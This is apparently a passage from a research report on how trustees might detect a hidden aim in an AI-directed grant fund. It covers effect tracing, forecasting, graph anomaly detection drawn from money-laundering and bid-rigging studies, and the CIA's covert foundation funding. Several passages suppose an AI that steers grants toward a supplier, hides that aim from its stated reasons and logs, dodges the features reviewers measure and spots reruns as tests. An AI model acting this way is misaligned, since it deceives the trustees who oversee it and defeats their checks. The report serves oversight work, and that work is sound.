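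A grant to a large think tank may pay for work on taxes, defence or climate, and the records seldom show which. Brulle and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, to estimate what share of each organisation's documents mainly concerned climate or energy. They multiplied that share by the organisation's spending. This gave about $36 million a year for climate work, compared with $616 million a year in total contributions. The method assumes that an organisation spends money on topics in proportion to the documents it publishes on them, so the estimate would mostly miss an expensive lobbying campaign that produced few documents.

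The study could not tie most of the grants to climate work or identify the original source of 74 per cent of all the money the organisations received. Of the grants it could trace, 13.7 per cent came through two funds that keep their donors anonymous. The study did not test whether money changed what the organisations wrote or what governments did.

Two other studies looked more directly at content. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) covers 40,785 texts from 164 organisations and reports that organisations with corporate funding were more likely to publish texts meant to polarise the issue. Companies may have chosen organisations that already wrote that way. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* attempts to link donors to particular claims, but so much funding data was missing that only 14 observations remained.

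Reviewers of an AI-directed fund would have an advantage here, because the fund knows where its money went and can require grantees to report how they spent it. They would still have to choose where to start. Brulle and colleagues reviewed 508 organisations and excluded 380 that showed no engagement with climate change. Someone who studied only the other 128 could mistake a foundation's general support for conservative causes for a specific interest in climate policy.

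### Effects that meet by accident

In any large portfolio, some grants will share an effect by chance. Suppose the rural health fund's grants could benefit 500 organisations, including insurers, universities and equipment makers, and each grant helps five of them at random. If the average organisation gains from two grants, about 160 will gain from three or more, and about two will gain from at least seven. A reviewer who looks for shared effects will therefore find many, and could probably tell a plausible story about each.

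Reviewers can also have an honest panel's grants traced just as thoroughly, by people who aren't told which portfolio is the fund's. If the panel's grants also combine to make some company hard to replace, the fund's three grants become much less suspicious. This check doubles the work, but without it reviewers don't know how many such patterns they would find in an honest fund's grants.

The supplier with the most customers gains from almost anything that makes clinics more digital, just as the local power company gains from every new scanner. Reviewers who ask who gains will therefore tend to find large organisations, whether or not the AI meant to help them. They can instead look for grants where the AI gave up value for patients and the supplier gained. If the AI paid $50,000 more for the supplier's training course when an equally good general one was available, the supplier's gain cannot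 be a side effect of choosing the best value for patients, though the AI could still have misjudged the courses.

A hidden aim can also fail and leave no effect to trace. AT&T's proposed merger with T-Mobile collapsed even though groups that had received AT&T grants supported it, so a reviewer who worked backwards from completed mergers would never have examined those grants.

Even successful plans can take years to show results. Bank of America gave its grant to the Greenlining Institute in 2010, both organisations commented in 2011, and Chicago Booth reports that regulators adopted a revised rule in 2015. Reviewers of the rural health fund might notice only when the five-year contracts expire that clinics are stuck with the supplier. By then the fund would have made 1,000 grants and spent $250 million. The supplier might also have bought its main rival, which would make it hard to tell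 how much of the dependence the grants had caused.

### Forecasting effects before paying

Trustees could avoid the delay by forecasting the combined effects of grants before paying them. ILAC advises evaluators to ask at the outset whether a programme of a given size could plausibly make an important contribution. Trustees could ask whether the grants together could plausibly make an important contribution to an unwanted outcome.

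For the three grants, forecasters might estimate an 80 per cent chance that staff learn only the supplier's system, a 50 per cent chance that clinics adopt the new format, a 70 per cent chance that they sign the long contracts, and a 60 per cent chance that no rival offers to pay their switching costs. If each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of dependence is

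0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 17 per cent.

Small errors in the estimates can change the result a lot. If every estimate is ten percentage points too high, the true chance is about 8 per cent, and if every estimate is ten points too low, it is about 30 per cent. Forecasters may also leave out a step, such as a state law that makes the format compulsory. They may also treat the steps as unrelated when one cause, such as the supplier's sales campaign, drives several of them, which would make dependence more likely than the product of their estimates.

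A rough forecast can still be good enough for a decision. Suppose the trustees could make the new format readable by any company's software for an extra $30,000. Clinics could then leave the supplier for $25,000. Dependence would cost the clinics up to $2.4 million in lost savings, so even an 8 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of about $200,000. The trustees should pay the $30,000 whether or not the AI has a hidden aim. Fisman takes a similar approach to corporate giving in *Hall of Mirrors*, a short summary of the regulatory study. He proposes telling regulators about the financial ties instead of banning the grants, because intent would be hard to prove.

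Trustees can learn how far to trust their forecasters by asking them to predict steps whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether 30 clinics will adopt the format within a year. They should also ask the AI for its own forecasts before it chooses grants. If it predicts early adoption well across the portfolio but repeatedly underestimates how much its grants will help one supplier, the trustees have a reason to look more closely. A single missed forecast is weak evidence, because honest forecasters also make mistakes.

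## Looking for unusual patterns in funding graphs

Anomaly detection can start without an outcome that worries reviewers, such as clinics that cannot leave a supplier, whereas effect tracing needs one. Reviewers map the network of funders, grantees and people around the fund, and a program picks out the parts that differ most from the rest. Researchers have measured error rates for similar searches for money laundering and rigged bids, but not for searches of AI-directed funds.

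### Building the graph

The first links in the rural health fund's graph run from the fund to its 200 grantees, each labelled with an amount and a date. These links come from the fund's own records, which do not include the grantees' other sources of income, so they do not show whether a clinic gets 5 per cent of its income from the fund or 95 per cent.

US tax filings fill part of this gap. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) extracted more than 10 million grants from the returns of 685,397 non-profits. The returns also name each organisation's leaders. But churches do not have to file, and the data exclude about a fifth of foundations because they filed on paper. The data also exclude grants to individuals and foreign organisations, which lack the tax number that identifies US non-profits. Software matched some recipients by name and address,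 and may have made some errors.

Shared board members link organisations in a funding graph. Board records can create false links between organisations when two people have the same name, and they miss ties such as marriages and old friendships. Subcontracts show where grantees send the money. If 40 clinics hire the same installer, the installer becomes a hub in the graph even though the fund never paid it directly. Outsiders can rarely see these contracts, but a fund can require its grantees to report them.

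### One algorithm, step by step

*oddball* (Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos, 2010) introduced an algorithm that compares the egonets of all the points in a network. A point's egonet consists of the point, its direct neighbours and all the links among them. The algorithm counts the points and links in each egonet and adds up the money. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) lists further features, such as the number of triangles.

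The program then fits the normal relation between pairs of features. In many real networks, the number of links grows as a power of the number of points, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent is near 1 when a point's neighbours are mostly not linked to one another, and near 2 when nearly all of them are.

Finally, the program scores each departure from that relation. If an egonet has *x* points and *y* links, and the fitted curve predicts *ŷ* = *Cx*^θ links, the score is

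max(*y*, *ŷ*) / min(*y*, *ŷ*) × ln(|*y* − *ŷ*| + 1).

The first factor is the ratio between the actual and predicted numbers. The second grows with the difference between them. Without it, tiny egonets would fill the top of the list, because one extra link can double their count.

Suppose the curve around the rural health fund is *x*^1.2, so an egonet of 20 points should have about 36 links. A charity with 40 links scores 1.7, while one whose 19 partners aren't linked to one another has only 19 links and scores 5.6. If the partners share so many directors and subcontractors that there are 120 links, the score is 14.6. The full algorithm also adds a measure of how far a point lies from all others, which detects an organisation that fits the curve but is far larger than any other.

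The shape of the fund's egonet depends on which links the graph includes. If the graph includes only the fund's payments, the egonet is always a star, because no links connect the grantees. *A Survey on Social Media Anomaly Detection* (2016) warns that the algorithm easily fails when a network does not follow the power law. A graph of a few hundred organisations may be too small to show whether it does.

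Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025), in *Needles in a haystack*, applied the algorithm to US corporate insiders, meaning executives, directors and major shareholders. They linked two people at the same company if they repeatedly traded its shares in the same weeks. About 2.9 million reported trades produced a network of 4,650 people and 7,007 links. When they kept the trade dates but shuffled the names within each company and period, the network had only about 1,450 links. Chance and shared reactions to news therefore cannot explain most of the original links.

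The highest-ranked person was a chief executive who faced a class-action lawsuit that arose from an accounting scandal and included claims of insider selling. Jaeger and colleagues treat this as a true positive, but a civil claim is only an accusation, and they report no other match among the top 100 names they checked. A different ranking of the same network put a cluster of 41 people near the top, 36 of whom belonged to one family. Relatives might trade together because they share inside information or a financial adviser.

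### Groups and learned patterns

Community detection searches for groups instead of single points. It commonly looks for sets of points with many more links among themselves than random linking would produce. For example, 60 grantees might each share directors with only six others, all within the 60. Any one grantee's egonet would look unremarkable, even though the group as a whole shares no directors with outsiders. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) describes earlier work that used this idea to find groups of firms that bid together intensely and rarely with outsiders.

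A graph neural network instead learns from past cases what to look for. Each point starts with a list of numbers, such as an organisation's age and income. In each round, the network combines each point's list with its neighbours' lists, so after three rounds the list reflects everything within three steps. The network then turns the final list into a probability of wrongdoing. During training, it adjusts how it combines the lists to separate the known cases from the rest as well as it can.

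Johannessen and Jullum (2023), in *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, built such a system with data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The graph had more than 5 million points and almost 10 million links, which included business roles as well as payments. The training labels marked customers known to the bank for suspicious behaviour. Everyone else was labelled clean, although some may have been undetected launderers.

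### How well detection works on money laundering

The value of past cases is clearest in *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, a project by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England. It simulated 1.8 million bank accounts, 1 per cent of them illicit, and compared programs trained on past cases with programs that flagged whatever was rare. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) compares a graph neural network with a standard program that examines transactions without a graph. *The Shape of Money Laundering* (Bellei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used real Bitcoin payments and classified small groups of linked accounts, about 2 per cent of which were labelled "suspicious".

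| Test | Illicit cases found | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, no past cases | 6% | 92–95% |
| Simulated payments, trained on past cases | 39% | About 60% |
| Same approach, flagging more accounts | 51% | 73% |
| Laundering data, no graph | 27% | 86% |
| Laundering data, graph neural network | 56% | 40% |
| Bitcoin groups, graph neural network | 84% | 76% |

The three data sets differ too much to compare with one another, but the comparisons within the first two are informative. Without past cases to learn from, the programs in the BIS project flagged any rare behaviour, and most rare behaviour is innocent. Seeing the whole payment network helped only modestly in that project. Banks working alone found 44 per cent of illicit accounts, and adding the network's risk scores raised this to 49 per cent.

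The Bitcoin labels come from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and not from criminal convictions. Elliptic assumed that money was probably being laundered if it moved from a known criminal service to a legitimate one without changing owner. A program that agrees with these labels has learned to reproduce the company's suspicions, which may be wrong.

Simulated data avoids this problem because its makers know which payments are illicit, but it can make detection look too easy. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) used a synthetic data set from IBM in which 0.1 per cent of transactions were illicit. Its graph neural network reached an F1 score of 0.68 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of illicit cases found with the share of flagged cases that are illicit.

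*TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores are too optimistic because the laundering schemes in older data sets come from a few fixed templates. The best graph neural networks scored 0.98, 0.80 and 0.71 on three of these data sets, but the best score on a new one with more varied schemes was 0.49.

### Rigged bids

Villamil and Kertész looked for cover bidding, in which firms submit bids they intend to lose so that a chosen firm appears to win a competition. They studied 200,065 contracts that district offices of the Philippine public works department awarded between 2017 and 2025. For each pair of firms, they calculated how often one should win when both bid, assuming every bidder in a tender has an equal chance. For example, if two firms meet in 12 tenders with four bidders each, each firm should win about three. The probability that a given firm wins nine or more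 is about 1 in 2,500.

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Villamil and Kertész flagged 8,728 of the 245,368 relationships they tested, or 3.6 per cent. In one district, two firms entered 171 of the same tenders, of which one firm won 164 and the other won none.

They then looked at ten offices that appear in official referrals or criminal charges, which are accusations, not proven cases. All ten had at least one flagged relationship in 2023–2025, but so did about three quarters of all offices. The share of an office's tenders that involved a flagged relationship was more informative. Two of the three offices referred for bid rigging were among the 12 with the highest shares nationally. Five of the other seven, which appear in cases about kickbacks or conflicts of interest, had below-average shares. The method seems better at finding the kind of wrongdoing it counts than corruption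 in general.

Counting losing bidders can make some suspect markets look clean, because firms can rig a tender by agreeing not to bid, which leaves one bidder and no losers. In markets with no flagged relationship, 32 per cent of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 15 per cent in other markets.

Villamil and Kertész review an Italian case with better labels, because a criminal investigation had identified members of a roadworks cartel. Firms in the most interconnected part of the bidding network were more likely to belong to the cartel. *Structural asymmetry as a fraud signature* (2025) reports strong detection for Brazilian health purchasing, but on synthetic cases.

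### Which aims would leave a trace

A launderer needs to get the money back, and a firm that loses a bid on purpose usually wants something in return. A witness in the Philippine investigations described payments to losing contractors, called by the local word for "salary". These returns create loops and repeated ties that a graph can show.

An AI may not need to get money back from its grants to achieve a hidden aim. The three grants for a course, a record format and software, for example, together kept clinics with the supplier. The graph would show the supplier as a popular vendor, just as it would show the largest vendor in an honest fund.

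An AI that steers money to an investor, or builds organisations to act for it, is more likely to leave structural signs. Each also has an ordinary explanation:

| Sign | What it could mean | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New bodies with almost no income except the fund's grants | The AI is creating organisations it can direct | New charities often start with one funder |
| Payments that pass through several grantees and return to an earlier one | Someone is taking a private gain | Grantees buy services from one another |
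| The same officers at several grantees | One group controls projects that seem independent | Few people in the field have the right skills |
| Intermediaries between the fund and the final recipient | Someone wants to obscure the source, as the CIA did with pass-through foundations | A university collects gifts through a separate foundation |
| Many grantees with one subcontractor | The grants serve the subcontractor | No other firm works in the region |

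Other aims would leave none of these signs. An AI that wanted to spread an idea could fund established universities where researchers already believe it. An AI that wanted to hold back mobile dental vans could reject proposals for them, and rejected proposals do not appear in a graph of payments unless reviewers add them. A single decisive grant, such as the one for the record format, would appear as only one link among 200.

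### Why honest funders look anomalous

Random giving is a poor standard for normal behaviour because honest funders do not give at random, and nearly every foundation would look like part of a scheme by comparison. Shekhtman and colleagues found that US funders of science made about 35 per cent of their grants in their home state, compared with about 5 per cent expected if location did not matter. The funders continued 69 per cent of their funding relationships the next year, compared with 8 per cent in a random network. Two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times as likely to share another as two funders picked at random.

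A specialist funder is more extreme, because it pays the same few organisations every year and those organisations work together. Organisations in a small field also share officers by chance. Suppose a state has 15 people who understand rural telemedicine, and each organisation in the field picks five of them at random for its board. Any two boards would have a 92 per cent chance of sharing at least one member. With 500 qualified people, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

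Reviewers can reduce these false positives by comparing similar organisations, such as a one-year-old clinic charity with other new charities, or a telemedicine funder with other specialist funders. Background information also helped in the laundering tests, where four types of graph neural network all ranked illicit payments slightly better when Chen and colleagues gave them profiles of the account holders. For a fund, it is difficult to find enough similar organisations to compare.

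Even a pattern that still looks unusual after a fair comparison does not reveal the AI's purpose. If 30 grantees hired the consultant who had written their applications, the graph would show the same cluster whether the AI aimed to enrich the consultant or merely favored polished prose. Jaeger and colleagues similarly concede that their network can rule out coincidence but cannot distinguish illegal trading from lawful coordination.

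### Ranking cases for closer reading

Defenders of the method can reply that a graph is useful even if it only helps reviewers choose which grantees or portfolios to read first. Villamil and Kertész propose this use and suggest starting with the 10% of offices where flagged relationships affect the largest share of tenders. According to Johannessen and Jullum, an alert at a typical bank leads to a brief inspection, then to a full investigation if doubts remain, and only then to a report to the authorities.

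Rankings can save a lot of work. In the BIS simulation, only 5 per cent of the 500 accounts with the highest risk scores were innocent. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at DNB reduced manual reviews by 51 per cent and detected 80 per cent of suspicious cases. Shahbazi and colleagues cite a graph neural network that rechecked a rule-based system's alerts and removed a third of the false ones while keeping 98.8 per cent of the true ones.

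These systems had past cases to learn from, but reviewers of AI-directed funds have none. The BIS programs that worked without past cases found 6 per cent of illicit accounts by flagging 1 per cent of all accounts. That is about six times better than picking accounts at random, but investigators would have to clear between 12 and 19 innocent customers for each guilty one. This might be tolerable if checking a grantee takes an hour with its file, though less so for the people under suspicion. Simulated funds with planted aims could supply training cases, but a program might learn patterns peculiar to the simulation, as Chen and colleagues suspect happens with the laundering data sets.

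A selector that knows which features reviewers measure can also avoid them. Chen and colleagues altered the laundering schemes in an existing data set so that a monitoring program would rate them as less suspicious. A graph neural network's F1 score then fell from 0.64 to 0.50. When they used a different type of monitor to guide the changes, the score still fell to 0.48, so an evader does not need to know which detector it faces. An AI that expected reviewers to look for new organizations and shared officers could fund only established clinics with several other donors. That would narrow its options, but the rural health fund's pool contains about 150 sound applications from the supplier's clients, and many of those might come from such clinics.

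## Investigations that claimed to find a hidden aim behind grants

From the early 1950s until 1967, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hid its aims by secretly paying American student, labour and cultural groups through charitable foundations. Such pass-through payments are one of the signs that graph algorithms search for. Journalists exposed the scheme partly by reading tax files. In the 1950s, two congressional committees investigated whether the country's largest foundations were using their grants for subversive ends. The first concluded that they mostly were not, and the second that some were.

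### How the CIA routed the money

*Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (Warner, 1999) is an internal history based on the agency's own files. A government panel declassified more of it in 2023, but many names and figures remain blacked out.

The CIA secretly funded groups to counter Soviet-backed organisations abroad. At first, an officer might hand over money and say it came from an anonymous donor. The sums soon grew too large for that story, so the agency created dummy foundations, according to the CIA's *Trial and Error*, a chapter of the history. A dummy foundation often gave money to a genuine one, which then made a grant to the group the CIA wanted to support. In 1966 a CIA study called genuine foundations the most effective cover, because members who didn't know about the CIA's funding could believe their group had respectable private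 donors.

One recipient was the National Student Association, which represented American students at international meetings. It received about $3.5 million up to 1966, and normally only its president and its international vice-president knew the source. Another was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which published magazines and held conferences for anti-communist intellectuals. *How Patman Expose Died* (Burke, 1967) also lists large payments from suspected CIA fronts to the American Newspaper Guild, a journalists' union.

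The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies, examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 foundations made between 1963 and 1966. It reported in 1976 that at least 108 of them, or 15 per cent, involved CIA money. The share was nearly half for grants for international activities and more than a third for grants in the physical, life and social sciences. These figures exclude the three largest foundations, Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. They also count grants instead of dollars, so they don't show how much of American foundations' spending on international work came from the CIA.

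### What worried the agency's lawyers

The danger came from a detailed form that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, introduced in 1957 for tax-exempt organisations. One part listed a foundation's donors for the IRS alone, and the other listed its grants and was open to anyone who asked. The instructions were confusing, so accountants often attached both lists to the public part, and IRS clerks filed them without noticing. Anyone who found such a file could see both the foundation's donors and its grants.

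In the same year, the Foundation Library Center opened in New York to collect information about foundations. Its head, F. Emerson Andrews, wanted to make it obvious which ones were fronts or tax scams. Andrews and several colleagues had already guessed that the government secretly backed many of them.

By 1962, the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, feared that Congress or the press would find the network. Representative Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, was campaigning against foundations' investment practices. IRS officials who knew the secret had warned that closer audits and computerised tax records would eventually expose the network. The office that managed the CIA's cover arrangements replied that its dummy foundations had had no significant trouble with the IRS. This was roughly true, but the office had overlooked the donor lists in public files.

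### Patman names the funds

Patman learned of the network from an IRS official in 1964. His subcommittee was investigating charities' tax exemptions, and the IRS was auditing the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a genuine New York foundation. On 10 August the official told Patman privately that the fund had a connection with the CIA. A CIA officer then confirmed that the agency had used the fund as a conduit, but the agency never gave Patman the further details he wanted.

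On 31 August Patman lost patience and announced the connection at a public hearing. He also named eight other funds that had given the Kaplan Fund almost $1 million between 1961 and 1963, according to *Fund Called CIA 'Conduit'* (1964), a newspaper report of the hearing. The eight included the Price Fund, the Edsel Fund and the Borden Trust.

After a closed meeting a few hours later, Patman declared that the CIA's role was of no interest to his inquiry, which concerned tax exemptions. The CIA also persuaded him to restrain a staff member who wanted to investigate the eight funds. The IRS restricted public access to the files of all nine funds and told its field offices to check new returns for misplaced lists. According to Time's *Pandora's Cashbox*, the story made a few headlines and then disappeared until 1967.

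The CIA kept using foundations and tried to hide its role better, but it could not withdraw the names that Patman had published. In October 1966 a study for the agency warned that outsiders could uncover most of the network from public records. Grants with CIA money were unusually large and concentrated in the small field of international activities, so they were easy to spot. According to the CIA history, the study found that "every grant led to every other" because of the way the agency moved its money.

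### How reporters exposed the network

By then *Ramparts*, a New Left magazine, had a source in Michael Wood, who raised money for the National Student Association. The association's president, Philip Sherburne, had told him over lunch about the CIA's funding. Kramer explains in *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much* that Sherburne wanted to break with the CIA and needed Wood to find other donors. Wood could not find enough, and could not tell the association's board why its income was falling. He lost his job and took a 50-page memo to the magazine.

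The Church Committee describes the source as a student leader whom the CIA had told the secret, but Kramer and the CIA history both identify the source as Wood, a staff member who had learned it informally. *Ramparts* said that Wood acted from conscience, while the CIA history suggests that he may have wanted revenge.

The reporters then looked for payments that would confirm Wood's story. They learned that four of Patman's eight funds had given money to two Boston foundations, which shared an address and both supported the student association. They also found that in 1964 the Price Fund had given $6,000 to a third Boston foundation, the Rabb Foundation, which gave the student association $6,000 the same year. The Rabb Foundation had also received $15,000 from one of the first two foundations, and soon afterwards paid $15,000 to the patron of the Congress for Cultural Freedom.

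On 13 February 1967 a *New York Times* reporter saw an advertisement for the upcoming *Ramparts* article and telephoned the association's new president, Eugene Groves, who admitted the CIA connection. The State Department confirmed it the next day. Dozens of reporters then followed the same trails through the tax files and within a week had linked the CIA to dozens of organisations. In March President Johnson accepted a recommendation that federal agencies stop secretly funding American educational and voluntary groups.

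### What the payments showed and what people supplied

Pattern evidence is whatever an outsider can infer from the payments themselves. Documentary evidence, taken here to include testimony, shows what the people behind the payments knew or intended. Investigators of the CIA network used both:

| Conclusion | Pattern evidence | Documentary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Kaplan Fund carried CIA money | Large gifts from eight obscure funds | An IRS official and a CIA officer told Patman |
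| The CIA paid the student association | Payments that led back to Patman's eight funds | Sherburne told Wood; Groves and the State Department confirmed it |
| The CIA paid many other groups | The same donors in their tax files | The association's officers named six more bodies |
| The aim was to counter Soviet influence | The recipients' anti-communist politics | The State Department's statement and, later, CIA files |

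The payments were good evidence that someone was using foundations as conduits, though one pair of equal sums proves little. If a foundation makes 20 grants a year, each for one of 20 equally common round sums, the chance that at least one grant matches a particular gift is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Ten separate gifts would all have a match by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

Even a perfect set of matches would not have identified the CIA, because a millionaire who wanted to support students anonymously could have used the same route. Burke notes that some foundations also mixed suspect money with other income, so nobody could be certain which grants the suspect money had paid for.

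Suspicion based on the type of grant would also have been unreliable. On the Church Committee's figures, a reviewer in 1966 who accused every foundation grant for international activities, except those from the three largest foundations, would have been wrong slightly more than half the time. That is a very good result for such a crude rule, but only because the CIA's share of the field was so high.

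The CIA's own study suggests that a careful reader could have done much better, though its author already knew what the payments were for. Outsiders had the public files for years, and some guessed the truth, but nobody proved it until officials and insiders had supplied the names. The grants alone might well have revealed a concealed donor, but probably not who it was or what it wanted.

Part of the aim was still disputed even after investigators had read the files. The Church Committee thought that the CIA had mainly wanted American students to present their own ideas abroad. But the agency also sponsored more than 250 students to attend youth festivals and used them for tasks such as reporting on Soviet and Third World figures. According to the CIA history, the agency never controlled the association. A tax file would show the same travel grant whether the student went to debate or to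 spy.

The CIA case may also make hidden aims look easier to detect than they are. Operations that handed cash to individuals left no grants for a reporter to find, and the CIA history describes these operations as the safest.

### The Cox Committee

In April 1952 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, to find out whether foundations were using their money for "un-American and subversive activities" or for anything else outside their stated purposes. The committee published its findings in the *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953).

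The committee sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations, interviewed more than 200 people and heard about 40 witnesses. It had less than six months to work after receiving its funding, and the Rockefeller Foundation alone had made almost 30,000 grants. The committee also failed to get the executive order it needed to read foundations' tax returns.

The committee concluded that the Communist Party had tried to infiltrate foundations and had captured a few small ones. The number of grants to communists and their sympathisers was "alarming" in total but surprisingly small as a share of all grants. For example, the Guggenheim Foundation had supported more than 2,000 artists and scholars. Government agencies had mentioned 40 of them unfavourably, and the committee considered another 41 very bad risks because they had ten or more citations. These 81 people made up about 4 per cent of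 those the foundation had supported. The committee attributed most such grants to gullibility, and noted that foundations had usually made them before the government exposed the recipients.

Critics had said that grants for Russian studies supported communism. The committee answered that studying a subject is different from advocating it. It also recalled that investigators in 1915 had feared that foundations would serve wealth and reaction, whereas critics now feared that they were enemies of capitalism. It thought both fears were unjustified. It mainly recommended that foundations account publicly for their money.

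The committee's most striking case was Alger Hiss, a former diplomat accused of spying for the Soviet Union, who had become president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. As far as the committee could learn, he took no official action there to help the communist cause. Evidence of a person's secret loyalty therefore did not show that it had affected any grants.

### The Reece Committee

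Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, signed the Cox report but added that the committee had needed more time. He then led a second inquiry and, according to Time, announced at its opening that there was evidence of a "diabolical conspiracy" to finance communism and socialism. The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion of Morals* reports that his committee could also examine political activity, propaganda and attempts to influence legislation. The committee concentrated on the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations and held hearings from May to July 1954.

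The 1954 report of the House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations defined subversion broadly, to include undermining principles that the committee's majority thought essential to American society. By that standard, the majority found that some large foundations had supported subversion by paying for work that promoted socialist and collectivist ideas.

Only the three Republicans on the five-member committee signed the report. One of them, Angier Goodwin, signed with strong reservations and then wrote that the Cox Committee had been right. The two Democrats, Wayne Hays and Gracie Pfost, refused to sign, calling the committee's procedures "barbaric" and complaining that its conclusions had been plain from the start.

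Philanthropy Daily notes that some critics considered the inquiry conspiratorial and typical of McCarthyism. SourceWatch's *Tax-exempt foundations* quotes a more sympathetic account, which blames the inquiry's failure partly on Hays's disruptive behaviour and credits the committee with showing how the big foundations promoted internationalism, social engineering and large research teams at big universities. The committee's lawyer, René Wormser, defended its work in a 1958 book, where he argued that political activity endangers foundations themselves.

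The defenders are right that foundations were spending large amounts of untaxed money with little public scrutiny, and that some people sat on the boards of several of them. The large foundations also had preferences, including one for international cooperation. Critics could reasonably dislike that preference, but the foundations stated it openly. The Ford Foundation, for example, had made the promotion of peace one of its main objectives.

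### Why the two accusations fared differently

In both cases, investigators argued that a set of lawful grants served a concealed purpose. Outsiders could check the accusation against the CIA. If Wood had invented the story, the sums in the tax files might not have matched, and Groves and the State Department could have denied it. The Reece majority had no comparable confession or payment record to show that the large foundations were concealing a plan. It relied mainly on its interpretation of what they had funded, and it defined subversion so broadly that almost any study critical of existing institutions could count as evidence.

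Reece and Goodwin sat on both committees, which considered many of the same foundations less than two years apart. The committees reached opposite conclusions mainly because they disagreed about what counted as subversive, and examining more grants would not have settled that disagreement.

The exposure of the CIA did not prove Reece right either, because the secret donor was the US government, which was paying to fight communism. According to the CIA history, the groups that the CIA supported were mostly liberal, so a critic who complained of a liberal slant in international grants would have noticed a real slant but given the wrong explanation for it.

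The Cox Committee made the opposite mistake. It praised foundations' international work as an effort to benefit the American people when the CIA had already begun to pay the student association. The CIA had yet to build much of its foundation network, and the committee had looked most closely at the largest foundations. But questionnaires were a poor way to find secret payments, since a foundation that was hiding its source of money was unlikely to disclose it. Reporters later saw some information about foundations' sources of income only because accountants had put it in the wrong place. In 1967, after the exposure, Representative William Ryan proposed to the House that every tax-exempt organisation be made to publish the sources of its income (Ryan 1967, *Control of the CIA*).

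### What an AI-directed fund changes

The CIA's secret came out because Sherburne found it hard to live with and Wood had a reason to reveal it. An AI-directed fund may have nobody in either position. A colleague might notice and report an aim that an employee planted, but if the aim emerged in training, there may be no person who knows about it. Trustees can question the AI, but they can't rely on its answer, whether it denies having a hidden aim or confesses to one.

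The fund's records could be much better than the tax files, because logs can preserve every application, score and instruction, along with the AI's written reasons. If an employee had told the AI to favour the supplier in the rural health fund, the prompt would be direct evidence, and trustees could read it the same day instead of waiting decades for it to be declassified. But an aim acquired in training would not appear in the prompt, and the AI could leave it out of its reasons. In the CIA case, officials began closing the files soon after Patman's hearing, so trustees should store a copy of the logs where neither the AI nor the staff who run it can alter them.

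Investigators can also rerun a model, which they can't do with a historical foundation. Nobody could find out what the Rabb Foundation would have funded in 1964 without the Price Fund's money. Suppose the rural health fund's logs contain an instruction to "prefer proven vendors". Trustees could run the same model on the same 1,000 applications 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. If it averages 80 supplier grants with the instruction and 60 without, the instruction caused the extra 20. Trustees would then have to ask whoever wrote the instruction whether they meant to help the supplier or just to avoid unreliable software.

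If the average is 80 both times, the instruction is not responsible, and trustees would have to look for the cause by changing the applications. Either test requires the exact version of the model and its original settings, so the fund should make sure its AI company keeps both. The AI might still recognise the rerun as a test.

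## What false alarms cost and how often to expect them

Hidden aims are probably rare, so even an accurate test could flag more honest funds than dishonest ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-directed funds have a hidden aim, and a test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 9 funds with a hidden aim and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct.

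That share depends heavily on the base rate:

| Funds with a hidden aim, per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Nobody has counted hidden aims in AI-directed funds, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Improving the test helps mainly if it reduces false alarms. With 10 hidden aims per 1,000 funds, catching all of them would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 17 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

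Reviewers could also run a second test on the flagged funds. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 8 correct flags and 2.5 false ones remain, so 77 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. But if both tests wrongly flag funds for having an unusual strategy, they will flag the same honest funds, and the second test will add little.

### Searching without a suspect

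The 5 per cent rate applies only when reviewers look for one thing. In the rural health fund, an honest selector makes 70 or more supplier grants about once in 20 tries. If reviewers have no particular suspicion and check 1,000 independent traits, each as common among the applications as the supplier, about 50 traits will appear in at least 70 grants by chance, and an average of 0.5 will appear in at least 80. A count of 70 found this way is therefore not evidence of a hidden aim. Even a count of 80 would appear for at least one trait in nearly 40 per cent of honest funds.

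The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of traits. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent across 1,000 traits, reviewers may flag a trait only if chance would produce its count less than once in 20,000 tries. The correction makes real tilts harder to catch:

| Traits checked | Grants with one trait needed for a flag | Chance of catching a fund that averages 80 supplier grants |
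|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 96% |
| 10 | 76 | 77% |
| 100 | 80 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 28% |

Reviewers who name ten suspected aims before they see the grants have a much better chance of telling a real aim from a false alarm than reviewers who check every trait. If reviewers name a trait only after looking at the grants, they have in effect checked every trait they might have noticed.

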